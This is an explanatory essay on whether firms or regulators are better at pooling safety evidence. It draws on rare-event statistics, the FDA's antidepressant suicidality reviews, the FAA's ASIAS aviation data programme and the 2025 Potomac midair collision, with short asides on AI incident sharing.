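# Industry-run safety information sharing compared with pooling by regulators

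## What does pooling safety information achieve, and who can do it?

Makers of drugs, aircraft, software and artificial intelligence keep records of what goes wrong with their products, but each maker's records cover little beyond its own products. Pooling means combining safety evidence from several firms to reveal patterns that no single firm could see. A public authority can do this when many firms send it reports, test results or applications for approval. Firms can also do it themselves through a consortium, in which companies, usually competitors, exchange safety information. Examples include ASIAS, the programme that the US Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry began in 2007; the information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs, through which firms in one sector warn each other of cyber threats; and the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI developers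 set up in 2023. How well such bodies can pool knowledge of risks compared with a regulator depends partly on how much evidence each can combine and partly on what firms are willing to tell each other or the regulator.

### Why one firm's records mislead

Rare harms seldom turn up in small samples. Onakpoya (2017), in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*, describes a "rule of three": if a medicine seriously harms one patient in 1,000, investigators must study 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If each patient runs an independent risk p, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) and drops to 5% when np reaches about 3. Companies bring most medicines to market after testing them on too few people to meet that standard for uncommon harms, so a trial that finds no such harm is weak evidence that a medicine is safe. Iwasaki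 and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, note that a team that observes no event among n patients could quite possibly observe three among the next n.

A single failure looks like bad luck or misuse, but people start to suspect a common fault after a few similar failures. Three is a reasonable threshold for suspicion. Singh (2016) gives comparable thresholds for screening EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of suspected drug reactions: at least three reports for substances under additional monitoring and at least five for the rest.

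Suppose, then, that five firms sell products with a shared fault that appears once in 10,000 uses, and that each firm observes 10,000 uses. Each firm should expect one case, and the pool should expect five. The Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing exactly k cases when the expected number is λ:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

Subtracting the chances of zero, one and two cases from 1 leaves the chance of at least three:

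P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2)

| Records available | Expected cases (λ) | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 1 | 63% | 8% |
| All five firms | 5 | 99% | 88% |
| Five firms, half the cases withheld | 2.5 | 92% | 46% |
| Three of the five firms | 3 | 95% | 58% |

A single firm will probably see the fault at least once and almost certainly fail to recognise it. About one time in three, at least one of the five firms will reach three cases on its own, but its engineers would have no reason to think that the defect lay outside their own product. Pooling cases makes the fault more likely to be recognised and gives engineers a reason to look beyond their own product. But withholding half the cases from the pool cuts the chance of detection nearly in half.

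This calculation depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the products share a cause of failure. If only one firm's product has the fault, the other four contribute 40,000 uses and no cases, the expected number stays at one, and pooling gains nothing. The second is that the records are comparable, which requires staff at every firm to notice the failure and describe it in terms that let an analyst match cases. If two firms file theirs under "user error", the pool works no better than it would without them. The formula also assumes that cases are independent and that the rate is equal across firms.

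Three cases in 50,000 uses, however, are weaker evidence of a shared fault than three in 10,000. If unrelated mishaps that look like the fault occur once in 10,000 uses, a pool of 50,000 uses will contain at least three cases 88% of the time even without a shared fault. An analyst therefore needs to know the baseline rate as well as the number of cases. The EU's medicines agency, EMA, uses the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of a drug's reports that concern a given reaction with the share among reports for other drugs.

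### Pooling by a regulator

Drug regulation is the clearest example of pooling by a regulator. US federal law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review in advance any study that tests an unlicensed drug on people in the United States, as well as any such study of a drug already on sale if the company wants to use the results commercially, for example to support a new use. *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009) points out that the FDA therefore has a record of virtually every company-supported trial on people in the country, along with reports of the results. No manufacturer has comparable information about its rivals' trials. FDA reviewers also use this information in their routine work. *FDA Often Looks Outside The Application, Review Documents Show*, a trade-press article in Pink Sheet on approvals in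 2013, describes them guiding trials to look for dangers associated with a whole class of drugs.

The FDA pooled safety data on a large scale when it studied antidepressants and suicide risk. In 1991 an advisory committee considered fears that fluoxetine (Prozac) might provoke suicide and found no clear evidence. Paediatric trials of another drug, paroxetine, revived the concern in 2003. Single trials could hardly resolve it. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* explains that they rarely include enough suicidal acts to test and usually exclude acutely suicidal patients. The FDA therefore asked every manufacturer with trials in children and adolescents to search for such events and submit them. The combined analysis, summarised in the FDA's 2004 *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications*, covered 24 trials of nine drugs and over 4,400 patients. Suicidal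 thinking or behaviour affected 4% of those on a drug and 2% of those on placebo; nobody died by suicide. The agency then obtained data on adults from eight firms and ended up with 372 trials and 99,231 participants. Many of these trials had one relevant event or none, but all 372 together contained eight suicides, 134 attempts, ten cases of preparation for suicide and 378 of suicidal thoughts alone.

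### Pooling by the firms themselves

A consortium has no comparable review that every product must pass, so it receives only what its members have agreed to send. But it may be closer to the evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes responsible AI developers and the companies that deploy their systems as having detailed logs of their own failures but no data from across the industry. A consortium could supply that industry-wide data without requiring anyone to hand their logs to an enforcer.

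This matters most where firms know far more about their products than the authorities do, because an authority cannot demand a record it doesn't know exists. Drug companies produce much of their safety evidence in trials that a regulator has reviewed beforehand, whereas AI developers accumulate a great deal of theirs after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that with a billion users running AI agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen repeatedly. According to *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026), CADE's summary of that report, developers often keep proprietary control over key information, and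 only a few jurisdictions have begun to write risk management requirements into law.

Billions of queries or better statistics may reduce a developer's need for its rivals' data, but real use produces failures that nobody thought to test for, and the two statistical methods described here both start from a failure that somebody has already named. Jones and colleagues repeatedly sample a model's answers to estimate how likely each query is to elicit a harmful response, then extrapolate how the highest of those probabilities grows with the number of queries. When they forecast from 900 samples to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* alters a model's weights so that the rare failure occurs more often and researchers can study it.

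The worked example has to be read differently for AI, however. Large developers' systems are used plenty, but too few of those uses have been examined and recognised as failures by a person or a monitoring system. A team that has traced two odd cases may learn more from a third case found by a rival than from another billion unread logs of its own.

An outside body can also examine several firms at once. In early 2026 the evaluation group METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation, and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR is neither a regulator nor a consortium, but like a consortium it depends on firms agreeing to take part.

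### Sharing, reporting and response

Demand for some form of information pooling in AI is strong. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked "information and incident sharing" second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among priorities for AI security. The category covers threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons, which are rather different things to ask a firm to share.

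The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities concerning frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge in several directions that doesn't depend on a particular event. Incident reporting is a one-way notice from a firm to an authority about a defined event that has already happened, usually required by law. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering, which falls mainly to the affected firm's own staff. For example, if a developer finds a new way to get past its model's safeguards, telling other developers is sharing. If someone then uses that method to cause harm that meets a legal definition, notifying the authority is reporting, and blocking the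 accounts and repairing the safeguard are response.

Sharing and reporting can both contribute to a pool, but they contribute different information. The Forum would leave most near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, to voluntary sharing. It argues that very broad reporting duties bury serious cases under trivial ones and discourage firms from volunteering early warnings. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts near misses and relevant threat intelligence as part of incident reporting. Under the Forum's scheme, an authority that relied on mandatory reports would learn of the harms but miss many of the warnings that preceded them.

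The Frontier Model Forum is not neutral, since its members would carry the reporting duties and its own channel would receive what the duties left out. It said in slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its concern about volume is still fair, as is its warning that firms will share less if joining a forum exposes them to new reporting obligations.

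### Six tests for a pool

Six tests help judge any pool of safety information, whoever runs it: coverage, candour, comparability, analysis, action and access. The antidepressant reviews illustrate all six, including one on which the FDA does badly.

*Coverage* means whose data the pool contains. For the adult review, the FDA required each company to list all its known trials, including those it proposed to leave out and why, and staff compared the lists with the agency's own files. A voluntary body can cover a whole industry if every firm joins, but it cannot force a firm to join. Even a pool with data from every firm can still have gaps. Patients at the highest risk of suicide almost never enter placebo-controlled trials, and most of the trials in the FDA's pool followed people for only eight to ten weeks, so the pool provided little evidence on long-term treatment.

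What pooling achieves also depends on *candour*, or whether the bad results are included with the good. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* uses the FDA's files to trace 105 trials of antidepressants for depression. The agency judged 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Companies and researchers published all but one of the positive trials but only 25 of the others, and ten of those 25 appeared positive in print because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes an earlier comparison in which 94% of trials looked positive in the journals, against 51% in the FDA's files. Outsiders could discover the gap because companies must register in advance every trial that they intend to use for FDA approval. Without such a list, a consortium has little chance of noticing what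 a member left out.

Cases can go missing even when nobody hides them. *Antidepressants in paediatric depression* cites a study in which spontaneous reports understated suicidal events by a factor of 2.5 compared with systematic assessment. In the worked example, the same shortfall would cut the pool's chance of reaching three cases from 88% to 32%.

*Comparability* took the FDA a lot of work. Each company had its own system for keeping trial records, so the agency gave all of them the same list of text fragments to search for, such as "overdos-", "suic-" and "gas". Some matches were false positives, such as "epigastric pain" for "gas", and FDA staff reviewed the companies' lists of these. Three trained raters then put each remaining event into one of seven categories, without knowing whether the patient had taken the drug or the placebo. In the paediatric review the FDA had hired Columbia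 University to classify the events, according to the medical news site MDedge. The adult trials involved too many participants for the agency to do the rating itself, so the companies or their contractors did it under the FDA's instructions. This arrangement is a modest weakness, and it suggests that common definitions matter more than who applies them.

Good analysis can reverse the first impression that pooled data give. Across all 372 adult trials, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour on an antidepressant were 0.85 times the odds on placebo, which looks reassuring. Stone and colleagues then divided the psychiatric patients by age. The odds ratio was 1.62 for those under 25, 0.79 for those aged 25 to 64 and 0.37 for those 65 and over. The result for the youngest group narrowly missed statistical significance, but their ratio for suicidal behaviour alone was 2.30, which was significant.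 The FDA's staff could compare age groups because they had data on individual participants. If the companies had supplied only totals, the analysis would have missed the danger to young adults. Even the full data could not settle whether the drugs affect deaths, because there were only eight suicides among almost 100,000 people.

*Action* concerns whether anyone can make firms respond. In 2004 the FDA directed the manufacturers of all antidepressants to add a boxed warning, and it listed 32 brand names although the trials had covered nine drugs. EMA's *Signal management* sets out what European regulators can do, from asking a company for more data or a new study to changing the product information or imposing urgent restrictions. In October 2026 the British regulator announced a new boxed warning for antidepressant patient leaflets (MHRA, 2026). A consortium can usually only recommend changes,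 persuade firms and perhaps expel members.

However, a regulator with the power to act may not act well. A Cato Institute article argues that the FDA's antidepressant warning appears to have increased youth suicide, which it was meant to prevent. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, Dawson and Pies (2026) interpret the evidence as pointing to a protective effect in adults and no increase in completed suicide among the young. Pooling revealed a pattern in suicidal thoughts and behaviour but did not determine which remedy to choose.

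The last issue is *access*, or who gets to see the findings. A closed consortium may keep its findings among its members, so that a smaller firm, a customer or an independent researcher has to discover the same danger again. Regulators do not always share more. FDA staff published their adult analysis in a medical journal, but most of the underlying trials had never been published, and *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* argues that the agency holds an enormous amount of data and releases very little of it. The FDA did not begin releasing the letters that explain why it had refused to approve particular products until September 2025. According to the US consumer group CSPI (2026), the agency had previously said it could not release them without changing its regulations, and the legal basis for the releases remains unclear.

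## How does aviation's ASIAS programme work, and who runs it?

ASIAS combines records from ordinary flights. Its founders had already worked together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership between government and industry that studied past accidents and agreed on ways to prevent more. As accidents became rarer, CAST had fewer to learn from, according to MITRE's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, and its members wanted to find hazards earlier. This required far more data than accident investigations could supply, and the airlines held much of it.

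### Two records of one landing

Suppose an airliner approaches a runway too high and too fast but lands without damage. Its recorders log speed, altitude and control settings throughout the descent. If the airline has a flight operational quality assurance programme, or FOQA, its staff routinely download these data and look for flights that went outside set limits. The pilots can also file a report under an aviation safety action program, or ASAP, which lets employees tell the airline and the FAA about safety problems, including their own violations, without fear of reprisal. Their report may explain why the aircraft was too high and too fast, for example because a controller changed the runway late and left them too little time to descend.

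A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union decides whether each ASAP report qualifies for protection. According to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general once urged the FAA to make clear to employees that the programme is not an amnesty and to spell out which incidents it excludes.

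Both programmes are voluntary for airlines, so the data have gaps. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) reports that, of the 44 airlines then in ASIAS, 39 supplied pilots' reports, 24 supplied FOQA data, 19 supplied reports from maintenance staff and four supplied reports from cabin crew. One airline told the auditors that it captured about 60 to 75% of its monthly flight data because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest.

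### How MITRE combines the records

An airline sends its data to the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, under a memorandum of understanding that the FAA does not sign (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Peripheral Vision*). MITRE acts as a trusted third party, meaning that it holds and analyses the pooled data but neither competes with the contributors nor enforces rules against them. But it has ties to the regulator, because it does this work at a federally funded research centre that the FAA sponsors.

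In the early years, airlines did not trust even MITRE to hold their flight data. The FAA (2020) told Congress that airlines would take part only if the data stayed on servers at their own data centres. MITRE's analysts had to run their queries across all these servers, which slowed the work and limited the tools they could use. The airlines later agreed to store the data centrally.

Before an airline submits a record, it removes details that identify the company and the crew. Further processing removes anything that would single out a flight, such as the aircraft's tail number. This makes it harder to match recorder data with the pilots' report, and the two are most useful together. An analyst has to know that both describe the same landing without knowing which landing it was. According to the FAA, the system encrypts flight-specific details and removes them before it merges the records.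 The encrypted version is presumably used to match them.

MITRE's analysts can then build what the FAA calls a flight story. They join radar data from departure, cruise and arrival into one track, then add the recorder data, the pilots' account, any air traffic controller's report, and the weather. Members did not agree to merge data on individual flights until 2015, eight years after the programme began, and in 2020 analysts were still doing much of the merging by hand.

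Written reports need more preparation because airlines sort them into different categories and a pilot may mention the airport only in the middle of a paragraph. MITRE translates the reports into a common vocabulary and uses software to classify them and extract the locations. Unlike the FDA in its antidepressant reviews, MITRE cannot impose common definitions on companies and can only ask an airline for better data.

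### What the airlines get back

ASIAS has a members-only website where an airline can benchmark its own results against a de-identified industry average. Suppose 2% of an airline's approaches to a certain runway are unstable, meaning too fast, too high or badly lined up. Its safety staff cannot tell from that figure alone whether the problem is their pilots' training or the approach itself. If other airlines have a similar rate at that runway and a much lower one elsewhere, the approach looks like the problem. Steve Charbonneau, who chaired the safety committee of the National Business Aviation Association, told Rosenkrans that he had used the site to assess the risk of overrunning the runways at Chicago Midway and to find out which runways had the problem.

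For some questions, a team investigates one hazard in depth using less processed data, which is called a directed study. The first directed study, on cockpit warnings about nearby terrain, led CAST to adopt changes in 2009. MITRE's analysts also track known risks continuously and search for patterns nobody has asked about. *No Turning Back* (Rosenkrans, 2011) describes how, at the time, they were looking for aircraft in dangerous states, such as an unusually steep bank, and working back to possible causes.

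CAST turns the findings into "safety enhancements", which may involve pilot training, cockpit equipment or air traffic procedures. The FAA can also publish an alert to all operators, as it did in 2014 about aircraft taking off with flaps in the wrong position. Airlines outside ASIAS therefore receive many of the conclusions, but members receive them earlier and can query the data themselves.

### Who chooses the questions

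For most of the programme's life, an executive board had to approve every analysis. It included officials from several FAA offices and NASA, as well as representatives of airlines, manufacturers and labour organisations. A member could propose a study, but one on private or business flying also needed approval from a separate joint committee for that part of aviation. The board approved few studies. Analysts had completed seven directed studies by January 2013 and ten by late 2015. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) later found that the FAA had no robust process for prioritising requests.

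The US Aviation Safety Team, or USAST, has since taken over from the board. It has two chairs, one from industry and one an FAA employee chosen by the agency's head, according to the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST) and Aerospace* (2025). In the current process, according to ASIAS, a tip from the field or machine learning applied to the data may reveal a possible hazard. A working group first assesses the hazard, and a second team decides whether to enter it in a national registry of safety issues. A specialist body such as CAST may then study it and propose remedies.

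### What the FAA can and cannot see

FAA officials help choose the studies and read the results, but they cannot look up an airline's record in the pool. Corey Stephens, an FAA analyst, told Rosenkrans in 2015 that the agency could not see data specific to an operator or use anything it learned in a study group for enforcement. In 2013 the FAA had only about 70 accounts with access to the confidential side of ASIAS, mostly for people who worked on CAST, the board or the programme itself.

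The FAA inspectors who oversee airlines had almost no access to ASIAS. They could often see the voluntary reports of the airline they supervised, and a few joined studies under strict non-disclosure rules. But they could not see national trends drawn from the confidential data, and the inspector general found in 2021 that this was still so. The FAA has agreed to know less about each firm so that more firms will contribute. The FDA, by contrast, could check each drug company's submission against its own files.

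### Legal protections and their exceptions

AVweb's *FOQA* lists three fears that held back flight-data programmes: that the FAA would punish pilots or airlines, that the public would obtain the data under the Freedom of Information Act, and that lawyers would demand it in civil suits. The law protects against the first two much better than against the third.

The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) set out a rule that is now section 13.401 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA will not use an operator's FOQA data in an enforcement action against that operator or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the operator must give the FAA aggregate data. The rule covers only programmes that the FAA has approved. ASAP has no equivalent regulation. Its protection rests mainly on agreements between the FAA, the airline and usually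 a union, which exclude acts such as crime, drug or alcohol abuse and deliberate falsification.

The main provision on confidentiality is section 40123 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*. It requires the FAA to withhold volunteered safety information if the agency's head finds that disclosure would discourage people from volunteering such information, that receiving it helps the agency do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties. The current wording also binds third parties that receive the information from the FAA.

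Information receives this protection only after the FAA issues an order under Part 193 of its regulations that designates the information as protected and explains why, as it has done for FOQA. A separate statute, the U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information*, directly bars the FAA from releasing several kinds of voluntary safety data to the public.

For years ASIAS had a simpler defence against information requests, because MITRE held the airlines' data and the FAA had nothing to release. That argument is weaker for the registry and the USAST, because the FAA takes part in both and receives information through them. The agency therefore proposed a new order in August 2025 and finalised it on 28 October 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* that the order covers safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records, and that the protection can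 last indefinitely. The order excludes information about possible crimes, intentional falsification, reckless conduct, substance abuse and some other misconduct. The FAA may still release de-identified or aggregate findings to explain a new rule or warn the aviation community.

One exclusion in the 2025 proposal covered information that showed a general "lack of care, judgment, or responsibility", a phrase that a strict official could apply to plenty of honest mistakes. The proposal also protected information about whether a company had adopted a recommended safety measure. Passengers would not be able to learn from the FAA which airlines had ignored the advice, even though adopting it is voluntary.

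Lawsuits remain the weak point in ASIAS's confidentiality protections. Members agree not to use ASIAS data for litigation, but their agreement does not bind injured passengers or judges. A court can still order an airline to produce its own records, including the names it removed before sending the data to MITRE.

### From a handful of airlines to nearly all of them

Sources differ on how many airlines founded ASIAS. ASIAS says seven airlines signed agreements in 2007, while MITRE says four initially agreed to share data. The inspector general counted 11 members when MITRE took over in 2007. They may have been counting different things.

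| Date | Airlines | Flights with recorder data | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4 to 11 | Under 1 million | No figure |
| 2011 | 40 | 7.7 million | 83,000 from airline staff |
| January 2013 | 44 | Over 9 million | Over 136,000 from airline staff |
| March 2020 | 45 | Over 31 million | About 500,000, including controllers' reports |

The number of airlines in ASIAS has barely changed since 2013 because few large ones remain to recruit, and mergers remove some members. The inspector general counted 41 in September 2020, and the FAA said they accounted for 99% of airline operations. In its latest figures, ASIAS lists 45 commercial airlines, 161 general aviation and on-demand charter operators and 17 helicopter operators, as well as manufacturers, universities and trade groups.

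However, membership figures overstate how much data the pool contains. In 2013 the members accounted for 95% of operations by the larger US airlines, but ASIAS had flight-recorder (FOQA) data for only about 41%. Some aircraft types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year were missing from the recorder data altogether, so a hazard specific to one of those types could have gone unnoticed there.

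### Why airlines and unions joined

Airlines had already seen cooperation work before ASIAS began. CAST had reported an 83% fall in the risk it set out to reduce, and many of the same people were involved in ASIAS. According to the FAA's report to Congress, the founders also agreed on governance, de-identification and data protection before anyone shared sensitive data.

Unions feared that an airline or the FAA would use a recording to discipline a pilot. Labour representatives sat on the ASIAS board, and the programme's principles forbid punitive use of the data. Within airlines, a typical FOQA programme also protects pilots by allowing only a "gatekeeper", normally a member of the pilots' association, to connect a flight's data with its crew.

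Small operators had the most to gain from the data. Charbonneau said a business operator making 1,000 flights a year would be very busy. If a hazard shows up once in 10,000 flights, such an operator should expect to see it once a decade. The business-aviation pool held roughly 17,000 flights in August 2015, enough to expect one or two cases, and 140,000 by March 2020, enough to expect about 14. Joining is free, but a member must regularly supply at least one relevant kind of safety data.

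Government pressure also helped. After the Colgan Air crash of 2009, the FAA publicly called on airlines to set up FOQA and ASAP programmes, which produce the data that ASIAS needs. It is hard to know how many airlines would have done so unprompted. Those that joined ASIAS seem to have been satisfied with the safeguards. Stephens said in 2015 that members had left because of mergers and bankruptcies, but never because someone had misused their data. He worked for the FAA and was recruiting members at the time, but Charbonneau, who spoke for operators, agreed.

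### Is it really run by industry?

Industry only partly runs ASIAS. The FAA chose MITRE to build and maintain the system, sponsors the research centre where MITRE does the work, and was planning in 2020 to buy components for a new version. In its report to Congress, the FAA said further development depended on federal funding and complained of the long budget process. Airlines pay to equip their aircraft, download data and run their own reporting programmes, but they don't pay to belong to the pool. The FAA has also helped to govern ASIAS from the start.

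The FAA also runs US air traffic control, so it contributes its own evidence, including radar data and controllers' reports. When a badly designed approach puts aircraft at risk, the fault may lie with the FAA rather than an airline. Airlines therefore have a reason to want the agency involved, because it can redesign the approach.

Industry still has considerable power. Airlines own the data they submit, can stop taking part, and help decide what analysts study. No regulation obliges them to adopt the resulting safety enhancements. ASIAS is best described as a publicly funded pool of mostly private data under joint control, so its record is weak evidence about what competitors would achieve if they had to organise and pay for a pool themselves.

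The Flight Data eXchange is closer to that case. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' worldwide trade body, runs it for carriers in many countries, which submit flight data and receive de-identified benchmarks in return. Like ASIAS, it lets an airline compare its performance with that of others, but no national regulator shares control of it. In 2011 Rosenkrans reported agreements on sharing data and methods among the FAA, the European Union, IATA and the United Nations' civil aviation agency. IATA can pool data from countries outside the FAA's authority, but it has no radar network of its own to match against the airlines' recordings and cannot change the approach to a dangerous runway.

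## Has ASIAS found dangers before they caused accidents?

ASIAS has found hazards that a single airline would have struggled to identify, and CAST has acted on some of them. It is much harder to show that this prevented a crash. The best-documented case is a failure, the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington. Pilots, controllers and radar had been recording close calls there for years, and air traffic controllers had asked the FAA to mark the place as dangerous.

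### What the pool has found

An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a digital map of the ground, and alerts the pilots if they seem too close to it. ASIAS began working on these warnings in response to increasing reports of false, unnecessary or overcautious alerts in Northern California. Pilots who hear many such alerts may react slowly to a real one. If aircraft from several airlines get them over the same hills, the most likely cause is the route or the map.

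This was the directed study that led CAST to adopt changes in 2009. The DOT Office of Inspector General says the findings eventually helped to identify other places across the country where alerts were frequent. That is a success for pooling because it revealed the danger before a crash. But judging whether the changes worked would require the rate of alerts per approach at the same places before and after them, and the inspector general's account includes only the list of new places.

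Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* credits ASIAS data with 19 safety enhancements, though the number of measures adopted is little evidence of how much they improved safety. The FAA also uses the data when it designs new routes, to check that a change of airspace won't create a new hazard. In its 2020 report to Congress, the FAA quotes Michael Quiello, a United Airlines executive who co-chaired CAST, as saying that one set of measures was the first CAST had approved against a systemic risk without a previous fatal accident. Quiello was not a neutral judge, and the remark comes from ASIAS's own tenth-anniversary publication, but it describes the change of method that CAST had hoped for.

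### How much credit does pooling deserve?

CAST's best-known figure, the 83% fall in fatality risk, covers 1998 to 2008. The first changes based on ASIAS data came after that period, so ASIAS can account for almost none of the fall. CAST's own work can account for only part of it, because airlines were also buying better aircraft, improving training and complying with new rules during those years. The FAA's own accounts of the figure credit new aircraft and regulations alongside CAST.

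The years after 2008 look like a fairer test. Between the Colgan Air crash of February 2009, which killed 50 people, and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person. But major crashes had already become so rare that luck could explain much of this. Suppose that without ASIAS there would have been one every eight years on average, or two in sixteen years. The chance of seeing none by luck alone would then be e⁻², or about 14%. On this record, ASIAS could have prevented two major crashes or none.

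There is also no control group, because nearly every large US airline joined. A better test would compare the rates of common events, such as unstable approaches, at airlines that joined early and airlines that joined late. ASIAS holds much of the data needed.

### What the auditors found

Congress ordered both of the inspector general's audits, the first after the Colgan crash and the second in a 2018 law. In the first, published in 2013, the auditors examined the FAA's progress in building ASIAS and whether its safety inspectors could use the results. They surveyed 893 inspectors and analysts at 26 field offices. Of the 475 who replied, only 292 had some knowledge of ASIAS, and 216 of those said national trends from the confidential data would improve their oversight. Inspectors who learn of a problem spreading at other airlines can look for it at the airline they supervise.

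The FAA had told the auditors in 2009 that in 2010 it would start giving trend data to the headquarters staff who write guidance for inspectors. By the time of the audit, it had postponed this until December 2015. Inspectors could use the non-confidential part of ASIAS, but most didn't, partly because other FAA databases held the same information.

The auditors also found that ASIAS was years away from predicting accidents, which was the FAA's goal for it. One tool in the FAA's plan, due in 2014, would have automatically searched flight-recorder data for early signs of trouble, including aircraft coming too close together.

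The follow-up audit, *FAA Has Made Progress in Implementing ASIAS, but Work Remains* (2021), found progress but repeated two earlier complaints. Inspectors still lacked the national trends, and they still made little use of the non-confidential data, now partly because they lacked guidance. The inspector general asked the FAA to set clearer priorities, give inspectors better data and explain what the non-confidential part was for. The FAA agreed to all three. The complaints mean that inspectors, who are best placed to raise a finding with an airline, might never hear of it. They don't mean that ASIAS had missed a particular danger.

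### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its final report a year later.

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a ceiling of 200 feet, while the jet was descending across the river towards runway 33. A helicopter at the ceiling, directly over the shoreline, would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glidepath, and the gap shrank if the helicopter strayed towards the middle of the river. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeters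 had probably read about 100 feet too low, so its crew thought they were under the ceiling. Several Army pilots told investigators they had believed the ceiling kept them clear of landing aircraft, but the FAA had not designed the route to do that.

Plenty of evidence of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport already existed.

| Evidence | What it contained | Who had access |
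|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | Each airline (its own reports), ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| NASA's confidential reporting system | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
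| Airliners' flight recorders | 5,328 cockpit traffic alerts and 78 orders to climb or descend, 2021 to 2024 | Each airline (its own data), ASIAS |
| Radar data in ARIA, an FAA risk-screening tool | 15,214 passes within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| Radar data in PDARS, an FAA traffic-analysis system | 5.6 passes a month within 500 feet, 2018 to 2025 | FAA air traffic staff |

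Several reports may describe the same event. Radar cannot show whether the pilots had each other in sight and were legitimately keeping apart, so most of the 15,214 passes were probably not near misses. The written reports were easy to overlook because the 85 from pilots were among 16,116 about the airport. Investigators counted them after the crash, when they knew what to look for.

### Evidence that nobody collected

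The largest gap in ASIAS was the Army, which did not take part. In the 13 months before the collision, military aircraft made 79% of the helicopter flights on the charted routes within five nautical miles of the airport. The Army also had no programme for studying its helicopters' flight data. Defence Department policy required one, but an Army official testified that the Pentagon had declined to pay for it. The Army's near-miss database contained 24 events from more than five years, none of them near the airport.

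Analysts checked the radar data afterwards and found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the ceiling at least once. The Army had not known that this was routine.

On the airliners' side, the problem was the collision-avoidance system, TCAS. It first gives a traffic advisory, a spoken alert that another aircraft is near, and if the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. To limit false alarms, TCAS suppresses resolution advisories below 900 feet during descent, and helicopters on Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33 well below that height. Traffic advisories still sounded there, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save them in the flight data that airlines send to ASIAS.

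ASIAS had detected some risk. Its data showed resolution advisories near two bridges, one upriver of the airport and one downriver, but could not show them close to the runway. Comparing the airport's advisory rate with those of other airports could not reveal the conflict that killed 67 people, and would have been reassuring. Aircraft near Washington received 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th out of 257.

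### Evidence that nobody analysed

Radar data did not have this gap. ASIAS had access to the ARIA data and to resolution advisories picked up by receivers on the ground, but its analysts did not actively monitor either. The FAA used PDARS mainly to study traffic efficiency and had never used it to track close encounters or helicopters flying above their altitude limit.

ARIA automatically picks out risky encounters and sends them to FAA staff for review. It flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls during that time. The reviewers were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, and two aircraft can pass very close without breaking one if a pilot has agreed to keep the other in sight. They also did not normally look up the voluntary reports.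 In 2022 the FAA began a process for examining patterns across many encounters, then suspended it after three months for revision. It had not introduced the process nationwide when the NTSB finished its report.

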